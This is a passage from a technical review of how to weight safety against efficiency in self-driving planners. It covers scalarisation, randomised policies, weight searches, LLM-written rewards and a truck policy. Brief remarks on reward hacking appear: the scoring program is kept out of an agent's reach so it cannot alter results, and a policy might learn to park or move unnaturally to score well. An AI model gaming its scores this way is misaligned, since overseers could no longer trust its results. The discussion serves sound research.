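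How much computation the method needs depends on the planner. A planner that adjusts a path continuously can handle the maximum by adding one variable and one constraint per objective, and Wilde and colleagues found that this does not make the problem fundamentally harder. But they prove that searching a network of possible paths becomes NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. On a network of 2,000 points, a version that limits the search came within 0.1 percent of the optimum, but took 250 times as long on average as an ordinary shortest-path search. It finished in under three seconds, which is still too slow for a planner that has to choose a path several times a second. Adding an estimate of the remaining distance allowed a much tighter limit, and the planner then found nearly optimal paths in hardly any extra time.

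Training a policy this way is harder because standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, and a maximum can't be split into steps. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with two steps that earn (0, 3) and (3, 0). If the ideal total is (3, 3), the whole drive has no shortfall. But if each step is scored separately with weights of 0.5, each falls short by 1.5 and the penalties add up to 3, so the learner would avoid a perfect drive. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) uses weighted sums and mentions the same difficulty with the alternatives.

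Other non-linear rules have similar problems. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) uses an invented example in which a spaceship flies to a planet and back to make a delivery. For each leg it can take a slow, safe route, a quicker route with a 10 percent risk of failure, or a teleporter that takes no time and fails 15 percent of the time. The aim is to finish as fast as possible with at least an 88 percent chance of success. The best fixed plan takes the quicker route out and the safe route back, which succeeds 90 percent of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average. A learner that applied the 88 percent rule at each decision would do the reverse. It would choose the quicker route back because that leg alone meets the requirement, and then only the safe route out would keep the whole trip above 88 percent.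 This plan also succeeds 90 percent of the time but takes 19.9 units, so the first plan dominates it.

These complications help explain why, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), weighted sums are still by far the most popular way to combine several objectives.

### Drawing lots between policies

Randomising can also fill a dent. If a company tosses a coin before each trip to choose between B and D, the averages over many trips are 0.80 for safety and 0.725 for efficiency, which dominates C. Changing the odds gives any point on the straight line between B and D. The spaceship's best fixed plan also lies in a dent, and Vamplew and colleagues beat it on both objectives by choosing between two plans at random. Their ship teleports out and takes the safe route back on 65 percent of missions, and takes the safe route both ways on the rest. It succeeds 90.25 percent of the time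 and takes 13.2 units on average.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* points out that the policies being mixed have to be neighbours on the outer edge of the front. An even mix of A and D averages 0.825 for safety and 0.625 for efficiency, while a mix of B and D with the same safety has an efficiency of 0.694.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that once random policies are allowed, the achievable averages have no dents, and weighted sums can reach the whole front. This only partly answers Das and Dennis, because the engineer still has to set the odds separately to get a particular mix of policies. At a safety weight of 0.556, for example, B, D and every mix of the two score 0.767, so the training run may return any of them. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), a study of trade-offs between performance and fairness, found that randomising adds nothing where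 the front already has no dents.

Whether a lottery is acceptable in a car is another matter. Take three invented policies:

| Policy | Crashes per 100,000 trips | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 20 |
| Steady | 11 | 17 |
| Reckless | 19 | 12 |

Randomly alternating between the cautious and reckless policies averages 10 crashes per 100,000 trips and 16 minutes per trip, which dominates the steady policy. Over a million trips, the fleet would have 100 crashes instead of 110. Before a trip's policy is drawn, each passenger also faces a lower crash risk than under the steady policy. If only crashes and travel time mattered, random alternation would be the better choice.

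But half the passengers would then ride at 19 times the risk of the other half, for no reason connected with their trip. Pedestrians and other drivers could not tell which policy was driving the car next to them. Someone with a train to catch may also prefer a reliable 17 minutes to a trip of either 12 or 20. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that such a mixture reaches its average only over many runs, and a passenger takes one trip at a time. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* suggests that choosing a patient's treatment by tossing a coin may be unethical. Choosing a reckless driving policy that way seems at least as bad, since it also endangers people who never agreed to the ride.

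A reasonable rule is to choose at random only between policies that would each be acceptable on every trip. B and D might meet this standard, but a reckless policy doesn't, however rarely the car uses it. The car should also choose only once, before the trip. If it chose again every second, it could start a lane change under one policy and abandon it under the other, and it might perform worse than it would under either policy alone. Often it makes more sense to choose based on conditions, with the brisk policy on a clear freeway and the cautious one near a school.

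Engineers often join tested points on a chart with straight lines, but a point halfway along such a line may represent a trade-off that the car cannot achieve unless it randomises.

### A sweep on a simulated freeway

Sunberg and Kochenderfer varied the reward weights to compare planners in a simulated freeway experiment, in which a car has a kilometre to make three lane changes. Every 0.75 seconds, the car either brakes or picks one of up to ten manoeuvres that combine a change of speed with a change of lane. The simulation rules out crashes, so the safety measure is the share of trips in which any vehicle brakes hard (by more than 4 metres per second squared) or drives very slowly. The efficiency measure is the share of trips in which the car reaches the left lane in time.

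The reward adds 1 for each arrival and subtracts the safety weight λ for each unsafe event, so λ is the number of arrivals needed to offset one unsafe event. The five values of λ are 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. One arrival offsets two unsafe events when λ is 0.5, and it takes eight arrivals to offset one unsafe event when λ is 8.

The other drivers range from timid ones, who want to do 27.8 metres per second and stay two seconds behind the car in front, to aggressive ones, who want 38.9 and one second. The planner can see positions and speeds but not temperaments. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested five ways of dealing with this, plus an upper bound:

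| Planner | Treatment of other drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-driver | Everyone drives like the average driver | Often arrives, with many unsafe trips |
| Naive | Differences are random noise that watching can't reduce | Very safe, but never arrives on more than 80 percent of trips |
| Mean-state | The average estimate for each driver is exactly right | Usually better than the two above, still overconfident |
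| QMDP | Estimates are uncertain now but certain one step later | Better than mean-state in most traffic |
| POMCPOW | Estimates can stay uncertain throughout the plan | As good as QMDP or better |
| Upper bound | The planner knows each driver's true temperament | As good as all the others or better |

Comparing two planners at one weight can mislead, so it is better to compare the whole curves traced by varying the weight λ. If both planners run at λ = 2 and one is safer but arrives less often, it may be a worse planner or just a more cautious one. If its curve shows greater safety at the same arrival rate for most or all weights, it is the better planner, whichever λ the company prefers.

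Changing the weight only selects among the policies a planner can produce. Suppose that half the drivers let the car in smoothly and the other half brake hard, and that the planner can't tell them apart. If it moves into every gap, it causes hard braking half the time, and if a higher λ makes it take only half the gaps, it causes hard braking at a quarter of all gaps. A planner that recognises the accommodating drivers can also take half the gaps, but without causing any hard braking. No value of λ lets the first planner do this, which is why better information about other drivers moved the whole front.

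The differences between the planners depended on how closely drivers' traits were related. When the traits were fully correlated, so that a fast driver was also an impatient one, a driver's speed was enough to infer the other traits, and mean-state, QMDP and POMCPOW all came close to the upper bound. When the traits were independent, POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, which clearly beat mean-state, but a sizeable gap to the upper bound remained. When the traits were partly correlated, the results fell in between.

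The curves also had dents, as well as the two kinks mentioned earlier, where a larger safety weight gave more unsafe trips. A perfect planner could not produce such a kink if the chart showed exactly what the reward function penalises. Let G be the average reward for arriving and U the average number of penalised events. If policy 1 is best at λ₁ and policy 2 is best at a larger λ₂, then

G₁ − λ₁U₁ ≥ G₂ − λ₁U₂ and G₂ − λ₂U₂ ≥ G₁ − λ₂U₁.

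Adding these gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(U₁ − U₂) ≥ 0, so U₂ can't be larger than U₁. A kink therefore means that the planner isn't finding the best policy, the chart plots something other than U, or the kink is sampling error. With 5,000 trips per point, the standard error of each share is at most 0.7 percentage points, so chance could explain only a small kink.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer give two reasons besides the mismatch between penalised events and unsafe trips. The planner's search is random and may miss the best plan. Most of the planners also use an inaccurate model of the other drivers, which more computing time would not correct.

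Their explanation for the kinks, which builds on that last problem, is that cautious cars are exposed to traffic for longer. Say a bold car covers 0.6 km before reaching its lane and meets 0.5 unsafe events per kilometre, while a cautious one covers the full kilometre and meets 0.4. If events occur independently, the share of trips with at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent, for the bold car and 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent, for the cautious one. The cautious car is safer per kilometre but less safe per trip. A planner with an accurate model would have allowed for the extra distance. Both kinks occurred with planners that lacked one, the mean-state planner in traffic with independent traits and the normal-driver planner in traffic with partly related traits.

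QMDP and POMCPOW performed only slightly worse when their models were wrong about how closely drivers' traits were related. Their performance dropped noticeably when drivers were more extreme than the models assumed, but only slightly when the models allowed for a wider range of drivers than the simulation contained. The main weakness of the study, as Sunberg and Kochenderfer acknowledge, is that the simulated drivers follow formulas designed for large-scale traffic flow, which may not describe how a person reacts to a car cutting in.

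Combining five weights, six planners and three kinds of traffic gives 90 points, or 450,000 simulated trips at 5,000 trips per point. If each point also required training a learned policy for 22 hours, as long as Jaeger and colleagues' policy took, the same sweep would take a single machine almost twelve weeks.

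## Searching many weights when each trial is expensive

Sweeping one weight takes a handful of trials, but the number multiplies when several weights vary together. Five weights at five levels each give 5⁵ = 3,125 settings. If each trial is a 20-second simulation of a planner, testing them all takes about 17 hours. If each setting needs a 22-hour training run, as in Jaeger and colleagues' work, the same search takes almost eight years on one machine.

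Some of this work is unnecessary, because only the ratios between weights matter. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), a paper on deciding whether a control problem needs reinforcement learning, therefore fixes one weight for each planner and searches the rest. Fixing one of the five weights leaves 625 settings. In *What is the Best Way to Optimally Parameterize the MPC Cost Function*, Stenger, Ritschel and colleagues (2022) cut a planner's eleven weights to five by fixing one and setting others equal to each other. They also searched powers of ten, from 10⁻³ to 10⁴, instead of equally spaced values.

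Most of the planners in this section use model predictive control (MPC). An MPC planner predicts the car's motion with a model and carries out only the first step of each plan before planning again.

The team still has to decide which settings to test. It can sample them at random, generate new settings from good ones, or use a statistical model to choose each trial. The best choice depends mostly on how many trials the team can run.

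### Hypervolume

To compare search methods, engineers need one number for the quality of a whole set of policies, and they usually use hypervolume. They first pick a reference point that is worse than any policy of interest on every objective. With two objectives, each policy covers the rectangle between its outcomes and that point, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once. With three objectives, it is a volume.

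Take policies A, B and D from the previous section, with a reference point of 0.6 for safety and 0.3 for efficiency:

| Policy | Width (safety above 0.6) | Height not yet covered | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.035 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.060 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 | 0.025 |

The total area is 0.120. Policy C, which cannot be found with any weighted sum, adds a strip 0.10 wide and 0.06 high, bringing the total to 0.126.

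The reference point affects how much each policy adds to the hypervolume. Policy A adds only 0.005 that no other policy covers, slightly less than C's 0.006. With a reference point of (0, 0), A's contribution rises to 0.020 while C's stays the same. Engineers should therefore fix the reference point before the search and compare only hypervolumes calculated from it. A larger hypervolume doesn't guarantee that the set contains the compromise a company wants.

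### Random sampling and evolutionary search

Random sampling draws each weight at random from its range. No trial depends on the result of another, so a team with enough machines can run them all at once. With 60 trials, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will test a setting in the best 5 percent, however many weights there are. But if good settings are rare, most of that 5 percent may still be poor.

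Random sampling often works better than a regular grid of the same size, because some weights hardly affect the driving. Suppose only two of the five weights have much effect. The grid's 3,125 trials then test just 25 combinations of those two, 125 times each, while random sampling tests 3,125 different combinations.

Evolutionary search uses earlier results to choose new settings. A popular version is NSGA-II, the second non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm. Stenger and colleagues started with 100 random settings. To make a new setting, the algorithm takes a random point on the line between two existing ones and adds a small random change to each weight. In each round, it tests 100 new settings, ranks them together with the 100 old ones and keeps the best 100. The undominated settings rank first, then those that would be undominated without the first group, and so on. Within each group,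 settings whose outcomes are farther from the others' rank higher, which keeps the selected settings spread along the front.

The first round is no better than random sampling, so the method needs several rounds to outperform it. At 22 hours per training run, one round of 100 runs takes three months on one machine.

### Bayesian optimisation step by step

Bayesian optimisation spends more computing on choosing each trial so that it needs fewer of them. The multi-objective version works as follows:

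1. Test a few random settings to get started. Stenger and colleagues used five.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to each outcome. This is a statistical model that predicts the outcome of any untested setting and gives a margin of error, which is small near tested settings and large far from them.
3. Fit another model that estimates how likely each setting is to be feasible, meaning that the car finishes the test without breaking a fixed limit.
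4. For each candidate setting, calculate the expected hypervolume improvement, which is the average amount by which its predicted outcomes would enlarge the hypervolume. Multiply this by the chance that the setting is feasible.
5. Test the setting with the highest result, add its outcomes to the data and go back to step 2.

Suppose the search has already found A, B and D, and two new settings are candidates for the next trial. For the first, the model predicts C's outcomes with certainty, which gives a gain of 0.006. For the second, it predicts a safety of 0.80 and an efficiency of either 0.80 or 0.50, with equal chances. An efficiency of 0.80 would add 0.020 and an efficiency of 0.50 would add nothing, so the expected gain is 0.010. The search therefore tries the second setting first, although its average efficiency of 0.65 is below C's 0.66. If the second setting had only a 50 percent chance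 of being feasible, its expected gain would fall to 0.005 and the search would try the first setting instead.

A simulation that ends early gives no usable outcomes, so failed trials need separate handling. Stenger and colleagues used the successful trials to fill in pessimistic predictions for the failed settings, instead of using a feasibility model. This worked significantly better than giving every failure the same bad score, which creates a sudden jump in data that a Gaussian process assumes to be smooth.

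### Which method suits which budget

Stenger and colleagues compared the search methods on a simulated urban road. They measured speed error, distance from the intended path, and acceleration as a sign of discomfort. A trial failed if the car strayed more than 1.5 metres or didn't finish the lap. They ran each method ten times and compared median hypervolumes, counting both the time spent choosing trials and the time spent simulating them.

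| Trials | Best method | Number of weights it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 300 | Bayesian optimisation | Up to about ten |
| About 950 | NSGA-II | Five here; more weights need more rounds |
| Over about 1,400 | Random sampling | Any number, if only a few matter |

All of these methods soon overtook a grid with six levels per weight, which needed 7,776 settings. Particle swarm optimisation, another evolutionary method, did about as well as random sampling.

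Surprisingly, random sampling won in the end. Bayesian optimisation slows down as data accumulate, but it finished behind even when Stenger and colleagues ignored the time spent choosing trials. They suspect that its choices also get worse once it has a lot of data. The test covered one planner on one road, so the exact crossover points may not apply elsewhere. It also didn't compare the searches with an expert-tuned setting, so it can't show whether any of them would have beaten a skilled engineer.

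The table's advice on the number of weights is a rough reading of this and similar studies. *Bayesian Optimization for Learning Nonlinear MPC in Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), for example, tunes eleven parameters of a robot's planner. When every trial is a long training run, Bayesian optimisation has an advantage because a team can rarely run more than a few hundred trials and the time spent choosing them hardly matters.

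### One search for the front or many weighted sums

An engineer can also trace the front with ordinary Bayesian optimisation by combining the test results into one score and repeating the search with different weights on the results. These weights are separate from the planner's own weights. Gharib, Stenger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Path-following MPC for Vehicle Guidance*, compared this approach with a single search for the whole front. They tuned seven planner weights and measured jerk, distance from the lane centre and how far the car stayed below the speed limit. Every setting had to keep the car in its lane and within limits on acceleration.

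| | 66 weighted-sum searches | One search for the front |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 19,800 | 2,500 |
| Running time | 7.5 days | 9 days |
| Hypervolume | 0.8517 | 0.8480 |

The single search came within half a percent of the other approach's hypervolume with an eighth of the trials. It still took longer overall, because choosing each trial became slower as the data and the front grew. If each simulation had taken about eight seconds longer, the two approaches would have finished at the same time, and with even slower simulations the single search would have finished first. It was also ahead early on, which matters to a team that can't wait a week for results.

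An expert had already tuned the same planner by hand, and Gharib and colleagues found the expert's setting "almost pareto-optimal". With that setting, the car followed the speed limit slightly more closely than with a nearby setting on the Pareto front, but strayed much further from the lane centre. The searches therefore improved little on the expert's compromise. Their main benefit was to provide alternatives, including a smoother one that Gharib and colleagues recommend for motorways. The simulated car behaved exactly as the planner's internal model predicted, which a real car would not.

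### A catalogue of settings to switch between

After a search produces a front, the car can use more than one point on it. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz, 2024) does this with a planner that keeps a simulated Volkswagen T7 on a racing line at up to 135 km/h.

The search tuned seven parameters: weights on errors in position, heading and speed; weights on jerk and steering rate; and two penalties for exceeding soft limits. It minimised two errors: the largest sideways distance from the racing line and the typical difference from the target speed. A setting was feasible only if the car stayed within its acceleration limits and a maximum sideways distance.

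Corners and straights may need different weights, so they ran two linked searches, one for each. A setting that failed in either search counted as infeasible in both. The searches used 50 random trials and 400 guided ones, and followed the steps above, with one Gaussian process for each error and a third for feasibility.

The resulting fronts contained many near-duplicates. Zarrouki and colleagues kept the best setting for each error, sorted the others into groups with similar outcomes and took one from each group. This left a catalogue of 26 settings: 11 for straights, 11 for curves and 4 compromises.

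A small neural network then chooses a setting from the catalogue every 1.6 seconds, based on the planned speed and turning rate for the next three seconds. Training it by reinforcement learning took about three hours. The reward is highest when both errors are zero. A reward based only on keeping the sideways error small could have taught the network to keep the car parked.

On the Monteblanco racetrack, where the network had trained, switching gave a better combination of the two errors than any fixed setting on the front. Its sideways errors were about as small as those of the best fixed setting for sideways error, and its largest speed error was about as small as that of the best fixed setting for matching speed. Switching also beat the fixed settings on a Las Vegas track that neither the search nor the network had used. It can outperform the front because the front contained only fixed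 settings, and switching makes new policies available. The paper gives these results only in plots, so there is no exact figure for the gain.

An expert's hand-tuned setting did about as well as a compromise setting from the Pareto front. An untrained network, which chose settings from the catalogue essentially arbitrarily, did about as well too. The improvement over the expert therefore came from learning when to switch settings.

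Zarrouki and colleagues call the method safe because every setting in the catalogue passed the feasibility test on its own. This doesn't guarantee safety, because switching between two controllers that are each stable can produce unstable behaviour, though it didn't in their tests. The larger limitation is that the study measures how closely a lone car follows a racing line rather than its crash risk, and even a car that follows its line perfectly can hit another car stopped on it.

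### Searching on safety and travel time

Le and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Optimal Weight Adaptation of Model Predictive Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, studied a problem closer to the trade-off between safety and efficiency. They simulated a self-driving car and a human-driven car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. They searched over two weights, one on acceleration and one on deviation from the maximum speed. Each trial ran 100 simulations and averaged their scores. A simulation's score was crossing time plus energy use, with a penalty of 1,000 if the cars came within 10 metres of each other.

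The search used 30 trials, five of them random, for each of 81 types of human driver. During a drive, the car estimates the other driver's type from recent movements and sets its own weights to match. In 5,000 test runs, 99.7 percent had no unsafe encounter, compared with 99.6 percent for an earlier method that adjusted the weights by a simple rule. Measures of time and energy use improved by 20.7 percent on average, so nearly all of the gain was in efficiency.

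A search like this can barely detect small differences in safety. At the final rate of about one unsafe encounter per 300 runs, most trials of 100 simulations would contain none. Le and Malikopoulos smoothed the penalty so that near misses also affected the score, which helps only if near misses are a good guide to real danger. The penalty of 1,000 also fixed the trade-off in advance, so each search returned one setting instead of a Pareto front.

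### Slow, fast and risky trials

For a learned policy, even a few hundred trials take weeks. Acharya Adde, Gottschalk and Ebert (2024) made 400 training runs of up to 16 hours each for *Hyperparameter Optimization for Driving Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a study supported by Volkswagen. The runs took about 30 days, with several running at a time on four graphics processors. The first 200, spread evenly over the possible settings, reached a best return of about 1,140, and 200 guided runs raised it to 1,193.

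They tuned learning settings, such as how far the policy changes at each update, and kept the reward function fixed, so they could compare runs by return. A search over reward weights has to compare outcomes instead, because changing the weights changes how the return is calculated.

But planner trials are getting faster. *TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved a racing planner and its simulator onto a graphics processor. This cut the time per trial from 171 seconds to 24, and to 3.5 when 1,024 trials ran at once. At 3.5 seconds each, the 3,125 settings from the start of this section would take three hours instead of six days. The drawback is that the search can use its results to choose new settings only after each large batch finishes.

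Bravo-Palacios and colleagues' Bayesian search found a setting that drove a real Lexus LC 500 around an oval track 2.44 metres per second faster on average than a hand-tuned one. Unlike in Gharib and colleagues' study, the hand-tuned setting was far from the best available. The search raised the weight on heading error 1,372-fold and cut the weight on rear-wheel torque about 200-fold. An engineer making small adjustments would be unlikely to get that far. The search tuned the planner's weights automatically, but Bravo-Palacios and colleagues still had to set a trade-off by hand, because the search maximised a single score in which they had chosen weights of 0.14 for speed and 0.8 for staying on the track without sliding.

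When tuning on a real car, a bad setting can also cause a crash. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) addresses this by testing only settings that, based on the results so far, are very likely to meet a minimum standard of performance. As results come in, the search expands this set towards the most promising settings. The method suits a planner that already has an acceptable setting to start from.

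### AI agents that write the reward terms

The searches described so far adjust numbers in a fixed reward formula, so they can't add a missing term. In a newer approach, a language model writes the formula as code, including its terms and weights. The team trains a policy with each candidate formula and returns the results to the model, which writes the next candidates.

The approach still needs a way to score the driving. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, argue that anyone who could write a good automatic score for driving could probably write a good reward function too, so they had people judge the driving instead. The language model GPT-4 wrote a group of reward functions, and the researchers trained a policy with each one in a driving simulator. People watched pairs of 30- to 40-second clips, picked the better drive and ticked boxes for what they liked or disliked.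 Their choices were converted into scores with Elo, the rating system used in chess. GPT-4 then used this feedback to change one term of a successful function or combine terms from two. The resulting policies did better than those from Eureka, an earlier method that builds only on the best candidate of each round.

Other projects reduce the human work. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) use several AI agents to plan the training, write reward terms, choose practice scenarios and review the results. The researchers measure success by the share of driving tasks, such as overtaking or merging, that are completed. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applies automated reward writing to a racing game, without a ready-made score and with limited human feedback. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous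 Driving* (2026), a language model revises a steering reward after reading summaries of lane errors and steering reversals. The model's first prompt excludes speed, which a separate policy controls, so this step can't balance smoother steering against a faster trip.

Results vary a lot between candidates. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate fails, so users need several runs to find a good one. Every failure takes a full training run, so it is important to learn as much as possible from each one.

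Li, Tan and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond Scripted Search* that earlier methods waste much of this information. In one search that used a fixed rule to choose which candidates to build on, 79 percent never appeared in a later prompt. Their system, ARBO, gives an AI agent a complete record of every reward function, its score, how each term changed during training, and any error messages. The agent searches this record with ordinary programming tools, keeps notes on what went wrong and decides what to try next. The scoring program runs outside the agent's reach, so the agent can't alter the results. A simple rule makes the agent start afresh after several rounds without improvement.

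With 128 training runs per task, ARBO reached an average success rate of 92 percent on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands. The five earlier methods, using the same language model and number of runs, reached between 64 and 79 percent. On traffic-signal control, where feedback on delays arrives at every step, all the methods performed about equally well. ARBO gained most where feedback was sparse and a low score alone revealed little about what had gone wrong. Crashes also provide sparse feedback, which is a reason to expect some benefit in driving, but Li, Tan and Wang didn't test it there.

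The choice of language model also made a large difference. ARBO achieved almost no improvement with a model that doesn't reason before answering. Results from GPT-4 in 2024 may therefore understate what current models can do. ARBO reads only text, so it can miss faults that are obvious on video, such as unnatural movement in a policy that scores well because of it.

These systems look for the reward function with the highest score, but a cautious policy and a brisk one can complete the same share of trips. To trace a trade-off, a team would have to report crashes and travel time to the agent separately and keep every undominated policy. It would also need to run the checks on crashing and parking described earlier, since reward code written by an AI can contain the same faults as a person's. Training would still be slow, since at 22 hours per run, 128 candidates would take 117 days on one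 machine.

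## Training one driving policy that works for any weights

Searching over the weights of a training reward is slow because every new setting needs its own training run. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input, alongside observations such as the car's speed and the positions of other vehicles. During training, the weights change from drive to drive, and the reward function uses the same weights the network receives. The network can learn to take a tight gap when the weight on time is high and to pass it up when the weight on safety is high. After training, an engineer can enter any weights and test how the car drives.

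Training one policy for all weights takes less training than a separate policy for each, because what the network learns under one set of weights often applies to others. Braking for a stationary vehicle, for example, is right under almost any weights, so the network has to learn it only once. Pathare (2026), in *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic*, calls it computationally infeasible to solve a separate learning problem for every possible weight setting. The thesis also describes an earlier truck policy that combined all operating costs into a single reward and performed much better after the researchers reweighted or rescaled the terms.

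### Choosing which weights to train on

A team can draw the training weights at random. If simulation is slow, the team can save time by concentrating on weights where better driving still seems possible. Pathare and colleagues do this for trucks with a 2023 method called GPI-LS (generalised policy improvement with linear support).

The four policies from the section on sweeps show how it works. A was the safest and D the most efficient, with B and C in between. Suppose that each training run finds the best policy for its weight:

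| Safety weight | Best score before the run | Best score after the run | Policy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.85 | D |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 | A |
| 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.793 | B |
| 0.556 | 0.767 | 0.767 | nothing better |
| 0.80 | 0.840 | 0.840 | nothing better |

After the first two runs, policies A and D tie at a weight of 0.643. A weight at which the leading policies tie is called a corner weight. Training at this one produces policy B, which creates two new corner weights, one where B ties with D and one where B ties with A.

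Checking only the corners is enough because the best score so far follows a straight line between them. The best achievable score is the highest of many straight lines, so it can only bend upwards. The gap between the two is therefore largest at a corner, and if training at every corner finds nothing better, no weight in between can do better either. This check takes five runs here, whereas the sweep in steps of 0.1 took eleven and couldn't rule out a missed policy. The method still can't find C, because it relies on weighted sums.

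Nobody knows in advance how much a corner will gain, so GPI-LS estimates it by combining the policies found so far, taking at each step the action with the highest predicted return under any of them. Pathare and colleagues train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gives each action a probability instead of a predicted return, so they take the action with the highest probability under any policy. This is a rule of thumb, since a policy can give a poor action a high probability. The next round of training uses the corner with the largest estimated gain.

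### A truck reward in euros

The simulated truck weighs 44 tonnes and drives along three kilometres of a three-lane highway in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. About once a second, the policy picks one of eight actions: keep a gap of one, two or three seconds, raise or lower the target speed by 1 metre per second, carry on as before, or change lane to the left or right. Conventional control formulas then do the steering and braking. Each step returns three separate rewards:

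| Objective | Reward in euros |
|---|---|
| Safety | 4.41 for arriving, −1,000 for a crash |
| Time | −50 per hour of driver's pay |
| Energy | −0.50 per kilowatt-hour |

The reward for arriving is the lowest possible cost of the trip plus a 20 percent profit. The crash penalty is the part of an insurance claim that the owner pays, so it leaves out most of the harm a 44-tonne truck can do.

The crash check from the section on objectives shows how lenient this is. With equal weights and no discount, a successful trip earns 0.73 euros, standing still until time runs out loses 2.78, and a crash halfway loses about 1,002. Driving therefore scores better than standing still even for a truck that crashes once every 855 km. Raising the safety weight doesn't help, because it multiplies both the arrival reward and the crash penalty. With all the weight on safety, driving still scores better for a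 truck that crashes once every 682 km.

The network gives every action three scores, one each for safety, time and energy. It multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, and a higher total makes the action more likely. Suppose the truck can only speed up or hold speed, and that speeding up scores −1 for safety, 3 for time and −2 for energy relative to holding speed. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the total is 1.2 and the truck speeds up with a probability of 77 percent. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the total is −0.8 and the probability falls to 31 percent.

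A second part of the network predicts how many euros the rest of the trip will bring for each objective. Training compares these predictions with what happened, applies the reward weights to the three differences, and makes an action more likely if its outcome was better than predicted. About half of the training experience uses the chosen corner weight. The rest uses weights from earlier rounds so the network doesn't lose what it learned with them.

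At every weight setting, a fixed safety filter also blocks any lane change that would leave too little room to the vehicle ahead in the current lane or to the vehicles ahead and behind in the new one.

### What the truck policy learned

Pathare and colleagues trained the policy for three traffic densities: an empty road, medium traffic with 7 other vehicles in a 400-metre window around the truck, and high traffic with 13. Training took 100 rounds of 10,000 steps for each density. They then tested 500 evenly spaced weight settings on five trips each, discarded every setting that led to a crash, and kept the remaining settings that no other dominated on driver cost and energy cost. A million steps split evenly among the 500 settings would give each about a dozen practice trips, so the network had to generalise from one setting to another.

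| Traffic | Policies on the front | Policies that arrived on all five trips | Their average speeds (m/s) | Their lowest total cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 | 19.0 to 23.0 | 3.74 |
| Medium | 22 | 11 | 19.4 to 22.1 | 3.90 |
| High | 17 | 5 | 18.4 to 20.5 | 3.77 |

On an empty road, a formula can check these results. At a constant speed v, the truck has to overcome a rolling resistance of 2,590 newtons and an air resistance of 3.6v² newtons. Driver cost per metre falls as 1/v, while energy cost per metre rises with v². The total is lowest when

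v³ = 13,889 × (time weight / energy weight).

With equal weights, the best speed is 24.04 metres per second. A 3,000-metre trip then costs 1.73 euros for the driver and 1.95 for energy, or 3.68 in total.

The cheapest learned policy that always arrived cost 3.74 euros, less than 2 percent more, but it drove at about 21 metres per second instead of 24. Up to that speed, driving faster lowered the total cost. Going from 19.0 to 21.2 metres per second saved 22 cents of driver's pay and added 13 cents of energy. Going from 21.2 to 23.0 saved another 18 cents of pay but added 59 cents of energy, far more than the formula predicts. Pathare and colleagues suggest that, at high speed, small variations in speed greatly affect energy use. Another likely cause is that the formula leaves out acceleration. Accelerating 44 tonnes from 20 to 24 metres per second takes about 54 cents of electricity.

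The policies that didn't always arrive are a bigger problem. On the empty road, two of the 19 policies drove at under 2 metres per second and covered less than 400 metres before time ran out. They are on the front because they used almost no energy and the 200-step limit capped their driver cost at about 2.80 euros. Their total cost of about 2.95 euros was lower than that of any truck that arrived, but their cost per metre was about seven times as high. In medium traffic, half of the policies on the front sometimes failed to arrive, as did 12 of 17 in high traffic.

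The empty-road front also has a gap, with no policies between 2 and 19 metres per second. Pathare and colleagues explain that trucks too slow to finish all have about the same driver cost, so only those that use the least energy remain undominated. This explains the gap only below 15 metres per second, the slowest speed at which a truck can finish in time. With weights of 0.3 for safety, 0.2 for time and 0.5 for energy, the formula gives a best speed of about 17.7 metres per second, and arriving at that speed scores higher than barely moving. The discount factor may be why no such policy appeared. At 0.98 per one-second step, a reward for arriving 170 seconds from now counts for only 3 percent of its value, so training at these weights favours a truck that barely moves.

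In medium traffic, the team compared its method with two alternatives after 50 rounds of training. The first was GPI-LS with a deep Q-network (DQN), an older algorithm that predicts each action's return and picks the action with the highest. With the software's default settings, it found fewer crash-free policies and a narrower range of trade-offs. The second alternative, the same PPO method without the safety filter, also left fewer crash-free policies on the front. Among policies that usually arrived, the full method had lower costs than either alternative.

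Two further measures, both taken over 50 weight settings, show how well the policy follows its input. Expected utility scores each setting by whichever learned policy does best under those weights, even if a different input produced it. Mean utility scores the driving that the network produces when given those weights. The PPO method scored 0.34 on expected utility and −0.30 on mean utility, while DQN scored −0.16 and −22.7. Entering the desired weights therefore doesn't reliably produce the network's best driving under those weights. With a penalty of 1,000 per crash, a few crashes would explain the difference. An engineer is better off testing many weight settings and choosing among them by the driving that results.

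The front includes only settings without a crash, so it can't show how many more crashes faster trips would cause. Five trips cover only 15 km anyway, which is far too little to measure a crash rate, as the next section explains.

### Driving styles in a simulated city

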